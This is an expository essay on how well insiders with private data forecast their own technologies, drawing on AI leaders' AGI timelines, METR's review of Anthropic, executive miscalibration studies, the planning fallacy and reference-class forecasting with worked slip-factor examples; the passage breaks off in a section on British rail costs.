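# How well insiders with private data have forecast their own technologies

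## What an insider forecast is and how to score one

People who build a technology usually have private information about it, such as unpublished test results and their employer's spending plans for the next year, and many use it to forecast when the technology will arrive. Insiders have made such forecasts for driverless cars, fusion power, spacecraft and new drugs. In 2026 the most prominent of them run AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if AI's scaling laws (the steady gains that come with more computing power) hold for another year or two. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

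People who give dates like these often suggest that anyone who saw what the companies see would agree. Amodei writes that people in his position could see where the trend was going, while to those who looked only at what AI could do at the time, it resembled the latest consumer app. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people with inside information had long been announcing that it pointed to short timelines, so nobody should be surprised when the next person to see it reacts the same way. An outsider has to decide how far to move towards an insider's date without being able to inspect the evidence behind it.

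METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came close to testing that suggestion in the autumn of 2026, when it spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence did change their minds, but it left them far from certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own staff were unsure of it too. METR was also estimating the current pace of progress, which is easier than forecasting the year in which a technology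 will reach a given milestone.

### Insiders and what they can see

An insider works on a technology, or for the organisation that builds it, and can see unpublished data about it. A project insider works on the project being forecast, rather than elsewhere in the organisation. Private information means the measurements, test results, plans and budgets that the organisation has not published.

By these definitions, METR's researchers were outsiders with private information, which is rare. People usually get private data through a job, which also brings loyalties, shares and a career, any of which might bias their forecasts. When an insider's forecast turns out right or wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the data or one of these other influences was the reason.

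Insiders also know less than the word suggests. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, points out that AI companies keep some secrets from their own staff, and that employees learn about competitors much as everyone else does, by waiting or by gossip. He reckons that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. He guesses that access to one company's private information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the median answer among the company staff he asked was similar. He was judging how much the information would help someone make AI go well, so his guess doesn't translate directly into accuracy about dates. But if it is roughly right, private information should help a good deal with a forecast for next quarter and rather little with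 one for 2030. Buck expects the advantage to grow if one company pulls ahead and stops releasing its best models.

The value of private information to a forecaster depends heavily on what it is about. The simplest kind is a measurement of the present system, such as an unreleased AI model's score on a standard test. Such measurements can change the conclusions drawn from public data. thezvi notes that someone who plotted only Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had made a single jump and otherwise kept its old pace, and that the unreleased models ruled this out. But a measurement shows only where the project stands now. To forecast a date, insiders must also estimate how much progress remains and how fast the project will make it, and they may know neither better than outsiders do.

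Some of what an organisation knows about its present system also comes from self-reports, which aren't quite measurements. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR put the speed-up of the company's progress at about two times. The two figures needn't conflict, because a person may finish his own tasks quickly and then wait for an experiment to run. But a forecaster who mistook the first figure for the second would be badly wrong. METR (2026) had already warned, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, that it is hard to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

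Insiders may also know their company's plans and budgets, including how many people it will hire, how much computing power it has ordered and what it intends to build next. Anthropic showed METR headcounts, computing figures and its own forecasts of how a future model would score. Outsiders can only guess at most of this. Insiders can also act on a plan. If the work falls behind, a manager with money can sometimes spend more to get it back on schedule. But a plan records only what the organisation intends, and the outcome also depends on physical limits, suppliers and regulators.

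Insiders may also have results from related but different conditions, such as a small version of the machine, a simulation, or a trial on an easier problem. They infer from these what the full system will do, and sometimes they are right. Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing computing power between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the rule before DeepMind published it, and he thinks it would have helped outsiders predict progress. Researchers derive such laws from many smaller training runs and apply them to larger ones, so their predictions depend on whether the pattern holds at the larger scale.

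A test score can be a measurement of the present system or only a related result, depending on the forecast. METR cautioned that the acceleration it found might be limited to well-specified tasks. A test score is a measurement for forecasts about such tasks, but for a forecast of when AI will run a research programme by itself, it is only a related result, and somebody has to argue that it carries over. Insiders seldom say which kind of evidence they are relying on.

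### Forecasts, targets and sentences that are neither

A forecast states what the speaker expects to happen, ideally with a probability. A target is a date set to direct work or win support, and the speaker may not expect to meet it. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for a model that can do AI research is a target. The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it, but the quote doesn't include the odds anyone at OpenAI would give of meeting it.

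A statement can be both a sincere forecast and an attempt to influence people. Hassabis, for instance, has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously, as Tom's Guide reports. He may well still believe his dates. Outsiders can't tell whether a speaker gives a date because he believes it, because it is useful to him, or both.

Other statements sound like forecasts, but no outcome could count against them. Amodei said that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025). He was giving the earliest date he thought possible, so arrival in 2045 would not contradict him. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" but gave no date (Anews, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026).

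Conditional forecasts are more respectable but nearly as hard to score. Amodei's near date depends on the trend continuing, which he called "not certain" in a January 2026 passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If the trend breaks, his forecast no longer applies and doesn't count as wrong. That is fair if he says in advance what would count as a break. Otherwise, any miss can be explained afterward as a break in the trend.

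### Scoring a date

The simplest score for a dated forecast is the slip factor:

slip factor = time the project took ÷ time forecast

The slip factor is the actual time to delivery divided by the promised time, both measured from the day of the forecast. If a company promises a machine in two years and delivers it in five, the slip factor is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A project that arrives on the promised day scores 1, and an early one scores less than 1. If the company had promised the machine in "two to three years", the same delivery would score between 1.7 and 2.5, and the scorer should report both figures.

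The slip factor depends on the starting day. Suppose the company, four years in, announces that it needs another six months, and then takes twelve. That second forecast has a slip factor of 2, regardless of how far the company missed its earlier one. A long project can produce a dozen forecasts, each with its own factor, but a scorer shouldn't count them as a dozen independent pieces of evidence, because they come from the same people making much the same mistake.

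The median slip factor is a better summary than the mean, because a project can finish at most 100% early but can be late without limit. Suppose a forecaster always says "two years", and his projects take one, two or four years equally often. His slip factors are 0.5, 1 and 2. The median is 1, so his date is a good middle estimate, but the mean is about 1.17, which makes him look optimistic. The median has another advantage when some of the projects are unfinished.

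For an unfinished project, we know only a lower bound on the slip factor. If the team promised delivery in two years and four have passed, the factor is at least 2, and that bound rises every month. Leaving out unfinished projects makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because those projects are disproportionately the late ones. Suppose ten teams each promise delivery in two years, and someone checks on them six years later. Four have delivered, after two, two, three and four years, and their average slip factor is about 1.4. The other six are still working, so each has a factor of at least 3. The median for all ten is therefore at least 3, more than double the average for the finished projects. Statisticians call such data *censored* and have standard methods for it, borrowed from studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends.

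Until the promised date passes, the lower bound is below 1 and doesn't show whether the forecast is right. Most of the AI leaders' current dates have not yet passed.

A slip factor is meaningful only if someone defines "done" beforehand. A machine that runs once in a laboratory and a machine that customers can buy may be ten years apart, and a scorer who chooses between them afterwards can get almost any slip factor he likes. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* notes that there is no agreed threshold for AGI or for superintelligence. Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). That test is debatable, but a system would either pass or fail it. By contrast, Axios' *AI models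 are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people could eventually see his company's GPT-6 Astra as the start of AGI. By that standard the date may already have passed, and nobody will know until later opinion settles.

Forecasts that give probabilities can be scored more finely. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the 20% forecasts comes true. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that Daniel Kokotajlo gives it above 50%. If it happens, the result favours Kokotajlo by somewhat more than 2.5 to 1 (0.5 to 0.2). If it doesn't, the result favours Erdil by somewhat more than 1.6 to 1 (0.8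 to 0.5). Neither outcome would show that one man is a good forecaster and the other a bad one, because calibration takes many forecasts to check. Even ten such events would barely be enough. If the events really happened half the time, a forecaster who gave each of the ten a 20% chance would still see two or fewer happen, and so look well calibrated, about one time in eighteen.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common way to rate probability forecasts with a single number. The scorer records 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, subtracts the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters therefore gain from being definite only when they are also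 right. Most insiders have given too few probabilities to compute a Brier score, so their forecasts have to be judged by the slip factor instead.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

Nobody should take the typical slip factor from a collection of well-known insider forecasts and apply it to the next forecast.

Base rates are hard to estimate partly because people remember some projects more than others. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 projects run disastrously late, and that people still write about 50 of those and 25 of the other 900. Two thirds of the published cases are then disasters, although the true rate is one in ten. Spectacular successes are remembered too, but ordinary projects are forgotten, and they make up most of the cases a base rate should count.

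The other problem is access. What an organisation tells the public may differ from what its people believe, and their internal estimates come out mainly through lawsuits, leaks and official or invited reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a less certain picture. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.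 Outsiders know of the difference because Anthropic invited METR in, and even then METR had to publish without most of the evidence it had found most informative. Outsiders have no such evidence about companies that invite no reviewers and are never investigated by a court or committee.

Cancelled projects bias the count the other way, making insiders look better than they are. An abandoned project never gets a delivery date, so it drops out of any table of delivery delays, even though never delivering is surely the worst kind of miss. Treating the project as unfinished on the day it stopped doesn't fully correct the bias, because projects that are running late are more likely to be cancelled. No one can tell from the famous cases alone whether this effect is larger than the opposite one from remembered disasters. Estimating a real base rate requires a list of projects drawn up before anyone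 knew how they would end. Famous cases can still show what the insiders knew at the time and how they used it to forecast a date.

People interpret insiders' forecast dates in three ways. Some think private data makes insiders better forecasters, so outsiders should move their own forecasts towards the insiders' dates. Others think insiders commit the planning fallacy, which means they underestimate how long their own project will take even though they know similar projects ran late. On this view, outsiders should correct insiders' dates using the record of a reference class, a set of comparable past projects. A third group thinks the dates are mostly targets or bids for support. Fortune reported a similar view among many researchers, who regard AI leaders' claims as marketing spin.

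## The view that private data makes insiders better forecasters

On this view, extra knowledge shouldn't make a forecast worse. An insider can read everything an outsider reads, and has private data as well. If the data are useless, the insider can ignore them and make the same forecast as the outsider. An insider should therefore do at least as well as an equally capable outsider, and better whenever the private data are relevant to the date being forecast.

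There is a mathematical version of this. Suppose both people give the average of the arrival times they think possible, weighted by probability, and both weigh their evidence correctly. Then:

outsider's average squared error = insider's average squared error + average squared gap between their forecasts

The gap term can't be negative, so on average the insider can't do worse. Suppose a machine will take either two years or six, with equal odds. The outsider forecasts four years and is always wrong by two, so his squared error is 4. The insider has a test result that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If it points to two years, he should forecast 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 years, and his average squared error is 3.36. The two forecasts are 0.8 years apart, and the square of that gap, 0.64, is the difference between 4 and 3.36.

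But an insider who trusts the test completely will forecast two years, and 30% of the time he will be off by four years. His average squared error is 4.8, so he would have done better without the test. Private data are certain to help only if the forecaster knows how reliable the data are.

An outsider can still learn from an overconfident insider. If the insider says "two years" and the outsider knows that the test is right 70% of the time, the outsider can adjust the forecast to 3.2 years. This works only if the insider would have said "six years" after a bad result. If the insider would have said "two years" whatever the result, that forecast contains no private information.

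### Where the extra knowledge comes from

Insiders see results early. Buck and Anders, whose Redwood Research post estimated that inside access is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, give two examples of larger leads. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, about seven months before releasing the model. It also kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months, although o1 was much better than earlier models in some areas. Seven months' notice may be enough to tell whether a better model will come out this year, but it adds little to a ten-year forecast unless the new result breaks the trend.

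Insiders also know what failed. Companies announce their successes but mostly keep quiet about their failures, so an outsider may be counting on an approach that insiders have already given up. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks with many steps wouldn't be enough for massive gains. They mention a scenario by Josh Clymer that depended partly on large gains from more reinforcement learning. Here the private information was a reason to expect slower progress, though people usually cite inside knowledge to support early dates. But a failure is informative only if the approach was at fault. A team that made a mistake or ran out of computing power may write off a method that a rival later gets to work.

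Knowing a company's budget helps a forecaster most when money is the main limit on progress. In that case, an insider who knows that the company has doubled its order for computing power, or has dropped a project without announcing it, can rule out dates that an outsider still has to consider. Knowing the budget helps much less when the obstacle is an unsolved scientific problem.

Insiders can also test their hunches, which an outsider couldn't do even with a copy of all the company's files. An insider who suspects that progress is about to stall can sometimes find out with a week of experiments. This only works if the small experiment resembles the full-scale problem and the insider wants to know the answer, which he may not if his own schedule depends on it.

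Outsiders benefit from insiders' private data only if insiders say what they believe. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* lists some reasons for company managers to be truthful, such as personal credibility, a long-term reputation and the need for a dedicated base of investors. These reasons are presumably weaker when a forecast looks so far ahead that the forecaster will have changed jobs before anyone can check it.

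### How large the lead is at AI companies

Buck and Anders divide what AI company employees learn into three kinds and rank them by how much they would help someone make AI go well. They rank knowledge of safety work and company attitudes first, including how companies train models to behave and how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second, and knowledge of algorithms and model designs comes last. However, the first kind is the least useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive, because details such as how a company shapes a model's character have little to do with the date, while capabilities and algorithms bear on it directly.

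They think that competition has removed most of insiders' lead in knowing about capabilities. Companies now tend to release models soon after training and testing them. OpenAI's lead over its rivals has shrunk considerably, so it probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months any more. When they wrote, Anthropic had no plans to release its Mythos model, but it had published test results one month after deploying the model internally.

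Buck and Anders doubt that the companies have many important algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind the closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. But they admit that developers probably trained the open models partly on the output of closed models, so the gap in performance understates how far behind the open developers' methods are.

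Some developments surprised insiders as much as everyone else. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about its method for training models to reason. These were all facts about the world outside the company, such as how the public would react or what a rival could do, which its private data didn't cover.

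According to Buck and Anders, some employees moderately revised their views on the risk of misaligned AI after learning how their companies train models and deal with alignment problems, while others say the proprietary information didn't change their views much. These reports come from Buck's acquaintances and concern risk rather than dates, but they count somewhat against the idea that anyone who saw the data would reach the same conclusion.

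The effect of the estimated 2.5 months is small now but may grow. If AI research speeds up, the same period will contain more progress. Companies may also sell more finished products and less direct access to their models, which would leave outsiders knowing less about what the models can do.

### Managers against analysts

Buck's figure is a guess, but earnings forecasts allow a proper test of insiders against outsiders. Managers publish forecasts of their own firm's earnings, stock analysts forecast the same number, and the company's accounts later show whose forecast was closer.

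Much of the early research found that managers' earnings forecasts were at least as accurate as those analysts issued afterwards, as Trueman notes in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts*. This is surprising, because an analyst who had seen the manager's forecast could have copied it.

In *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012) compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share. Managers were more accurate when their own actions affected earnings in ways that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, such as when the firm had unusually high inventories, had excess capacity or was making a loss. A manager with a full warehouse has a good idea whether he will cut prices or halt production, which an analyst has to guess. Analysts were more accurate when a firm's fortunes moved with macroeconomic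 factors such as GDP and energy costs. The two groups did about equally well at the industry level, even though analysts are supposed to be industry specialists.

Part of the managers' advantage here is control rather than knowledge, because they were forecasting the results of decisions that they would make themselves.

Later research mostly agrees about the economy but is less clear about industries. *When Micro Firms Speak Macro* (Holstead, Kalay and Sadka, 2022) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which analysts tended to forecast better than managers in industries that are more sensitive to outside shocks. It also cites Darrough and Russell's finding that analysts' forecasts for a stock index were more accurate than the sum of forecasts for the individual firms.

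Kumar and Lin found that analysts underreact to bad economic news, but much less if their employer also has an active macroeconomist. Some of the outsiders' advantage may therefore come from working with macroeconomists, whom a company could hire too.

David Maslar, Matthew Serfling and Sarah Shaikh studied more than 60,000 management earnings forecasts from 2002 to 2017. *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that the accuracy of managers' forecasts relative to analysts' rose by about 6.5% in the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, even though a recession seems like the sort of event analysts should forecast better. Share prices also moved over 28% more in response to a given amount of news in a manager's forecast than in normal times, mainly when the news was bad. That makes sense if investors find bad news more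 credible because managers have less reason to invent it.

The three researchers think managers did better because they got timely information about their own operations and could respond to it. Managers didn't need to have predicted the recession, because once it had begun, its effects on a firm showed up first in that firm's own orders and costs. One recession isn't enough to show how large the managers' advantage usually is, but it suggests that the subject of a forecast matters less than whether the missing information is inside the firm or outside it.

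### Finance chiefs and the stock market

In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied company insiders' forecasts of something their private data could hardly help them predict: the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They used 40 quarterly surveys of finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, from between 2001 and 2011. Along with a forecast of the return, each executive gave a low figure and a high figure, and saw a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below the low one and a one-in-ten chance that it would exceed the high one. If the executives were well calibrated, the return would land between the two figures 80% of the time. Over more than 13,300 forecasts, it landed between them about 36% of the time.

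The ranges were far too narrow, averaging 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns since 1950 covered 42.2 points. Returns fell below the range about as often as they rose above it (30.5% and 33.2% of the time), so optimism doesn't explain the misses. The executives widened their ranges when markets were volatile, but not nearly enough. In the more volatile half of the quarters, only 23% of the ranges contained the actual return. Their central forecasts also had no detectable predictive power.

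The low hit rate shows that people who run a company's finances can badly overrate what they know about a related subject, but not that private data are useless. Ben-David and colleagues asked the executives about the stock market instead of their own firms partly because private information would play a greater role in forecasts about the firms.

A smaller part of the study fits less well with the view that insiders forecast better. In 2007 the researchers asked the executives to forecast the return on their own companies' investments that year, again with a range. The ranges implied a standard deviation of about 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for the returns on capital of public companies in 2001–2007. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to do so for their own projects. The benchmark is rough, and the researchers couldn't see how the projects turned out. Some executives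 may have had good private reasons to be confident, but their private knowledge would have to be remarkably good to justify a sevenfold difference.

Experience corrects this overconfidence only slowly. According to *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up study, finance chiefs widen their ranges after market returns fall outside them, but their strong initial confidence limits how much they learn. They get this feedback every year, while someone who forecasts a new technology may wait ten years to learn that the forecast was wrong.

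Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?*, used survey data on more than 20,000 British firms and found that better-managed firms forecast both their own turnover and GDP more accurately. Those firms were also more confident in their forecasts, and their accuracy justified that confidence. Some forecasting skill evidently carries over from a firm's own affairs to the wider economy.

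The research on managers and finance chiefs suggests that private information helps most when the answer depends on facts already inside the organisation or on decisions its own people will make. The release date of a model that a company has just finished training depends largely on such facts and decisions, so an outsider should move his estimate a long way towards the insider's. The arrival of AGI also depends on rivals, suppliers, regulators and research that nobody has done yet, so the outsider should move much less, even if the insider sounds equally sure of both dates. If the insider gives a range for AGI, the finance chiefs' results are a reason to widen it.

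## The view that insiders should be corrected by the record of similar projects

The finance chiefs were far too sure of their stock market forecasts, but they guessed too high about as often as too low. People who forecast their own projects usually underestimate how long the work will take. Those who would correct an insider's date by the record of similar projects accept that insiders know more, but they think most of the extra knowledge is about the project itself and does little to correct this bias.

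*Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, an extract from one of the psychologist's books, describes how he and his team forecast their own project without first considering the record of similar ones. He had assembled the team in the 1970s to write a high school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

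The team carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took another eight years, for a slip factor between 3.2 and 5.3, and no school ever used it. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's range and the outcome a fluke, and one committee is weak evidence anyway. Oddly, Fox's own first estimate was also about two years, although he already knew how the other teams had done. As an insider who also had the outsiders' evidence, he should have had the best forecast in the room, but he hadn't connected the other teams' history with his own team's future until Kahneman asked.

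Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the team's approach the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the project itself. Fox took the outside view when he answered from the results of similar projects.

### How a plan hides the ways to be late

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that became a 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. They noted that scientists and writers are notorious for this, even when they have missed many earlier schedules, and that engineers underestimated how long power station repairs would last. Wishful thinking explains some of the error, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

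Proponents of this view argue that people forecast from a plan, and a plan describes how the work gets done. Late materials, a strike or bad weather can delay a builder. Each of these problems is unlikely, but there are many of them. If 20 independent problems each have a 5% chance of delaying a project, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The project will therefore probably be late, even though a planner who went through the list would be right to judge each problem unlikely.

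A planner also won't foresee everything that could delay a project. Kahneman's team lost time to divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, which nobody would have put in a schedule. Many planners know there will be delays they can't foresee, so they add a margin. Kahneman and Tversky think the margin is rarely big enough, because people start from the planned date and don't move far enough from it.

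According to Kahneman and Tversky, knowing a case closely or being intensely involved in it makes it seem unique, so that other projects seem irrelevant. This weakens the argument that private data can't hurt because an insider can always ignore it. A perfectly rational insider could, but a real one may pay so much attention to the test results that he never asks how long such projects usually take.

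### Students and their theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested whether people forecast this way. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they would submit. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average, the 33 students in the main comparison predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. The other four still hadn't finished when the records stopped two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. Only 30% of the students met their own best estimate.

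The researchers also asked the students how many days they would need if "everything went as poorly as it possibly could". The average answer was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own worst-case estimate.

Students who predicted a later date still generally finished later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. An outsider would have done better to multiply the predicted times by about 1.6 than to discard them.

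Buehler and colleagues also tested whether students made optimistic predictions just to look diligent. They asked another 104 students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and told some of them that the researchers would check the predictions. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects by the predicted time, and they finished 37% of them by then. They seem to have believed their predictions, but the same may not be true of insiders who have investors to impress.

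Another group of students thought aloud into a tape recorder while they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about problems they had had before. When asked, most of them could remember a project that had run late, but they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that project more than they did when explaining a friend's lateness. A student who blames a broken printer for a late essay has no reason to expect the next one to be late. Buehler and colleagues admit, though, that the students may have picked occasions that really were exceptional.

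Reminding people of their record wasn't enough to change their forecasts. In a further experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some first recalled that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were still too optimistic. Others also had to work out what date this habit implied for the new assignment and describe how they might end up finishing then. Their average error was a tenth of a day, compared with 1.3 days for students who got no such prompt, and 60% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29%.

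But the individual forecasts were no closer to the truth. The typical miss was 1.9 days with the full exercise and 1.8 days without any prompt. Enough students had become too pessimistic to balance those who were still too optimistic. If they had all assumed they would finish a day before the deadline, as they said they usually did, they would have been far too pessimistic on average, because for some reason they finished this assignment earlier than that.

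Outsiders also overcorrected. Buehler and colleagues gave other students information about the people doing the assignment and asked them to predict when those people would finish. The people doing the assignment had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers thought much more about past performance and possible problems but were no more accurate.

There is good evidence that people are biased towards early dates, but much weaker evidence that thinking about the past makes a particular forecast more accurate. A treasury that funds a hundred projects can gain a lot from removing the average bias, because the remaining errors partly cancel out, but someone who wants to know when one technology will arrive gains less.

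### Correcting a date

Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The forecaster doesn't try to predict the particular events that will delay the new project.

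Suppose that an insider says a machine will be ready in four years, and that ten similar projects had these slip factors:

1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3.0, 4.5

The median slip factor is 1.5, so the corrected forecast is 4 × 1.5 = 6 years, which the project has an even chance of meeting. Someone who needs more certainty, such as a manager deciding when to close the factory that the machine will replace, can use 2.2, the slip factor that eight of the ten projects stayed within, and get 4 × 2.2 = 8.8 years.

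A forecaster can learn very little about the worst cases from ten projects. The slowest had a slip factor of 4.5, which would mean 18 years, but the next project could be slower. If the slowest had instead taken 45 times as long as promised, the median and the eight-in-ten figure would be the same, but the forecast based on the mean would rise from 7.6 years to almost 24. When overruns have a long tail like this, the median date is fairly safe to use, but an estimate of the average delay or the total bill may depend almost entirely on one disaster. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes that have no precedent.

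Abandoned projects also belong in the class of similar projects. If ten teams were like those Fox remembered, four would give up and six would finish in seven to ten years. The median for all ten would fall between the two slowest finishers, so it would be near the top of Fox's range. There would be no date by which eight of the ten had finished, because only six ever would.

### Which projects count as similar

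The corrected forecast depends on the choice of class. An impact case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, credits the method with replacing subjective judgements with "objective empirical data". Somebody still has to decide which projects to include, though the data themselves may be objective. In the example, an insider might argue that the four slowest projects used outdated methods and shouldn't count. The median of the remaining six is 1.25, which lowers the forecast to five years. A sceptic might reply that only the five slowest were as ambitious as this one. Their median is 2.2, which raises the forecast to 8.8 years.

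Kahneman and Tversky recognised that choosing a reference class is a compromise. A broad class has plenty of cases, but many may not be comparable, while a narrow one may have too few to show the range of possible outcomes. A forecaster can at least choose the class before looking at the slip factors, and give results for two or three defensible classes to show whether the choice changes the date much.

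A new technology may have no obvious class of similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some forecasts were essentially unique, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and that an expert making one has to rely entirely on the details of the case. But for new products, they suggested comparing how far projects overran instead of how much they cost. A rocket and a medicine have little in common, but both have forecast dates that can be checked. Projects in very different fields may be late for the same reasons, because the same sort of people planned them in the same way. The slip factor relies on this idea.

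Forecasters can build a reference class for almost anything, including AGI, from the dates that earlier insiders gave for technologies that didn't yet work, but it may not be a good one. Flyvbjerg says that the outside view helps most when a project is new to the organisation but uses familiar technology, such as a city's first tram line. He accepts that choosing the right class is harder when the technology is unfamiliar. A tram builder knows that trams are possible and roughly what has to be done, while a developer of a new technology may need an idea that nobody has had yet. A slip factor from one kind of work might be far too small or too large for the other.

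### When the details should count

An insider will often reply that his project is different. Sometimes he is right, and Kahneman and Tversky's procedure allows for this. The forecaster starts from the average for the class and moves towards the insider's estimate, but only as far as that kind of evidence has proved able to predict outcomes:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (insider's estimate − class average)

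Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions and results. It is 0 if the predictions were useless and 1 if they were perfect. If nobody has calculated it, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could correctly say which of two cases would do better. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives a rough value for *r*. Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when such books average 4,000. If he could correctly say which of two books would sell more 80% of the time, *r* is about 0.6, and he should forecast 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

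The same correction works roughly for dates. Suppose the insider with the four-year machine says his team is unusually well organised and will finish on schedule, with a slip factor of 1.0. We can use the class median, 1.5, as the class average. If evidence like his would put pairs of projects in the right order 80% of the time, *r* is 0.6 and the corrected slip factor is 1.5 + 0.6 × (1.0 − 1.5) = 1.2, which gives 4.8 years. If it would be right only 55% of the time, *r* is 0.1 and the forecast is 5.8 years, close to the 6 years we would forecast without his evidence. The disagreement is then about whether teams that looked well organised in the past were less late, which both sides can check.

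Some details of a project deserve a great deal of weight. If the machine already works and only awaits delivery, the record of teams that had just begun is the wrong comparison. Kahneman allowed for this when he asked Fox to think of other teams at the same stage as theirs. An insider has a good reason to forecast an earlier date if he can show that the usual cause of delay is gone, or that he has reached a later stage than outsiders realise. His staff's enthusiasm isn't a good reason, because the late projects presumably had enthusiastic staff too.

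Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that a forecast pulled towards the average will almost never predict an exceptional success. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional.

Moderately good private information should also narrow the forecast range less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one project should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for the class. With an *r* of 0.4, that is 92% as wide, so an insider could have useful information and still have to give a range of dates nearly as wide as everyone else's.

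### British railways and the Edinburgh tram

The method's first official use was to forecast costs rather than dates. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had found that rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, after adjusting for inflation. Cost forecasts hadn't improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that if bad data or poor models were to blame, the errors would average near zero and shrink as the models improved, and neither had happened.

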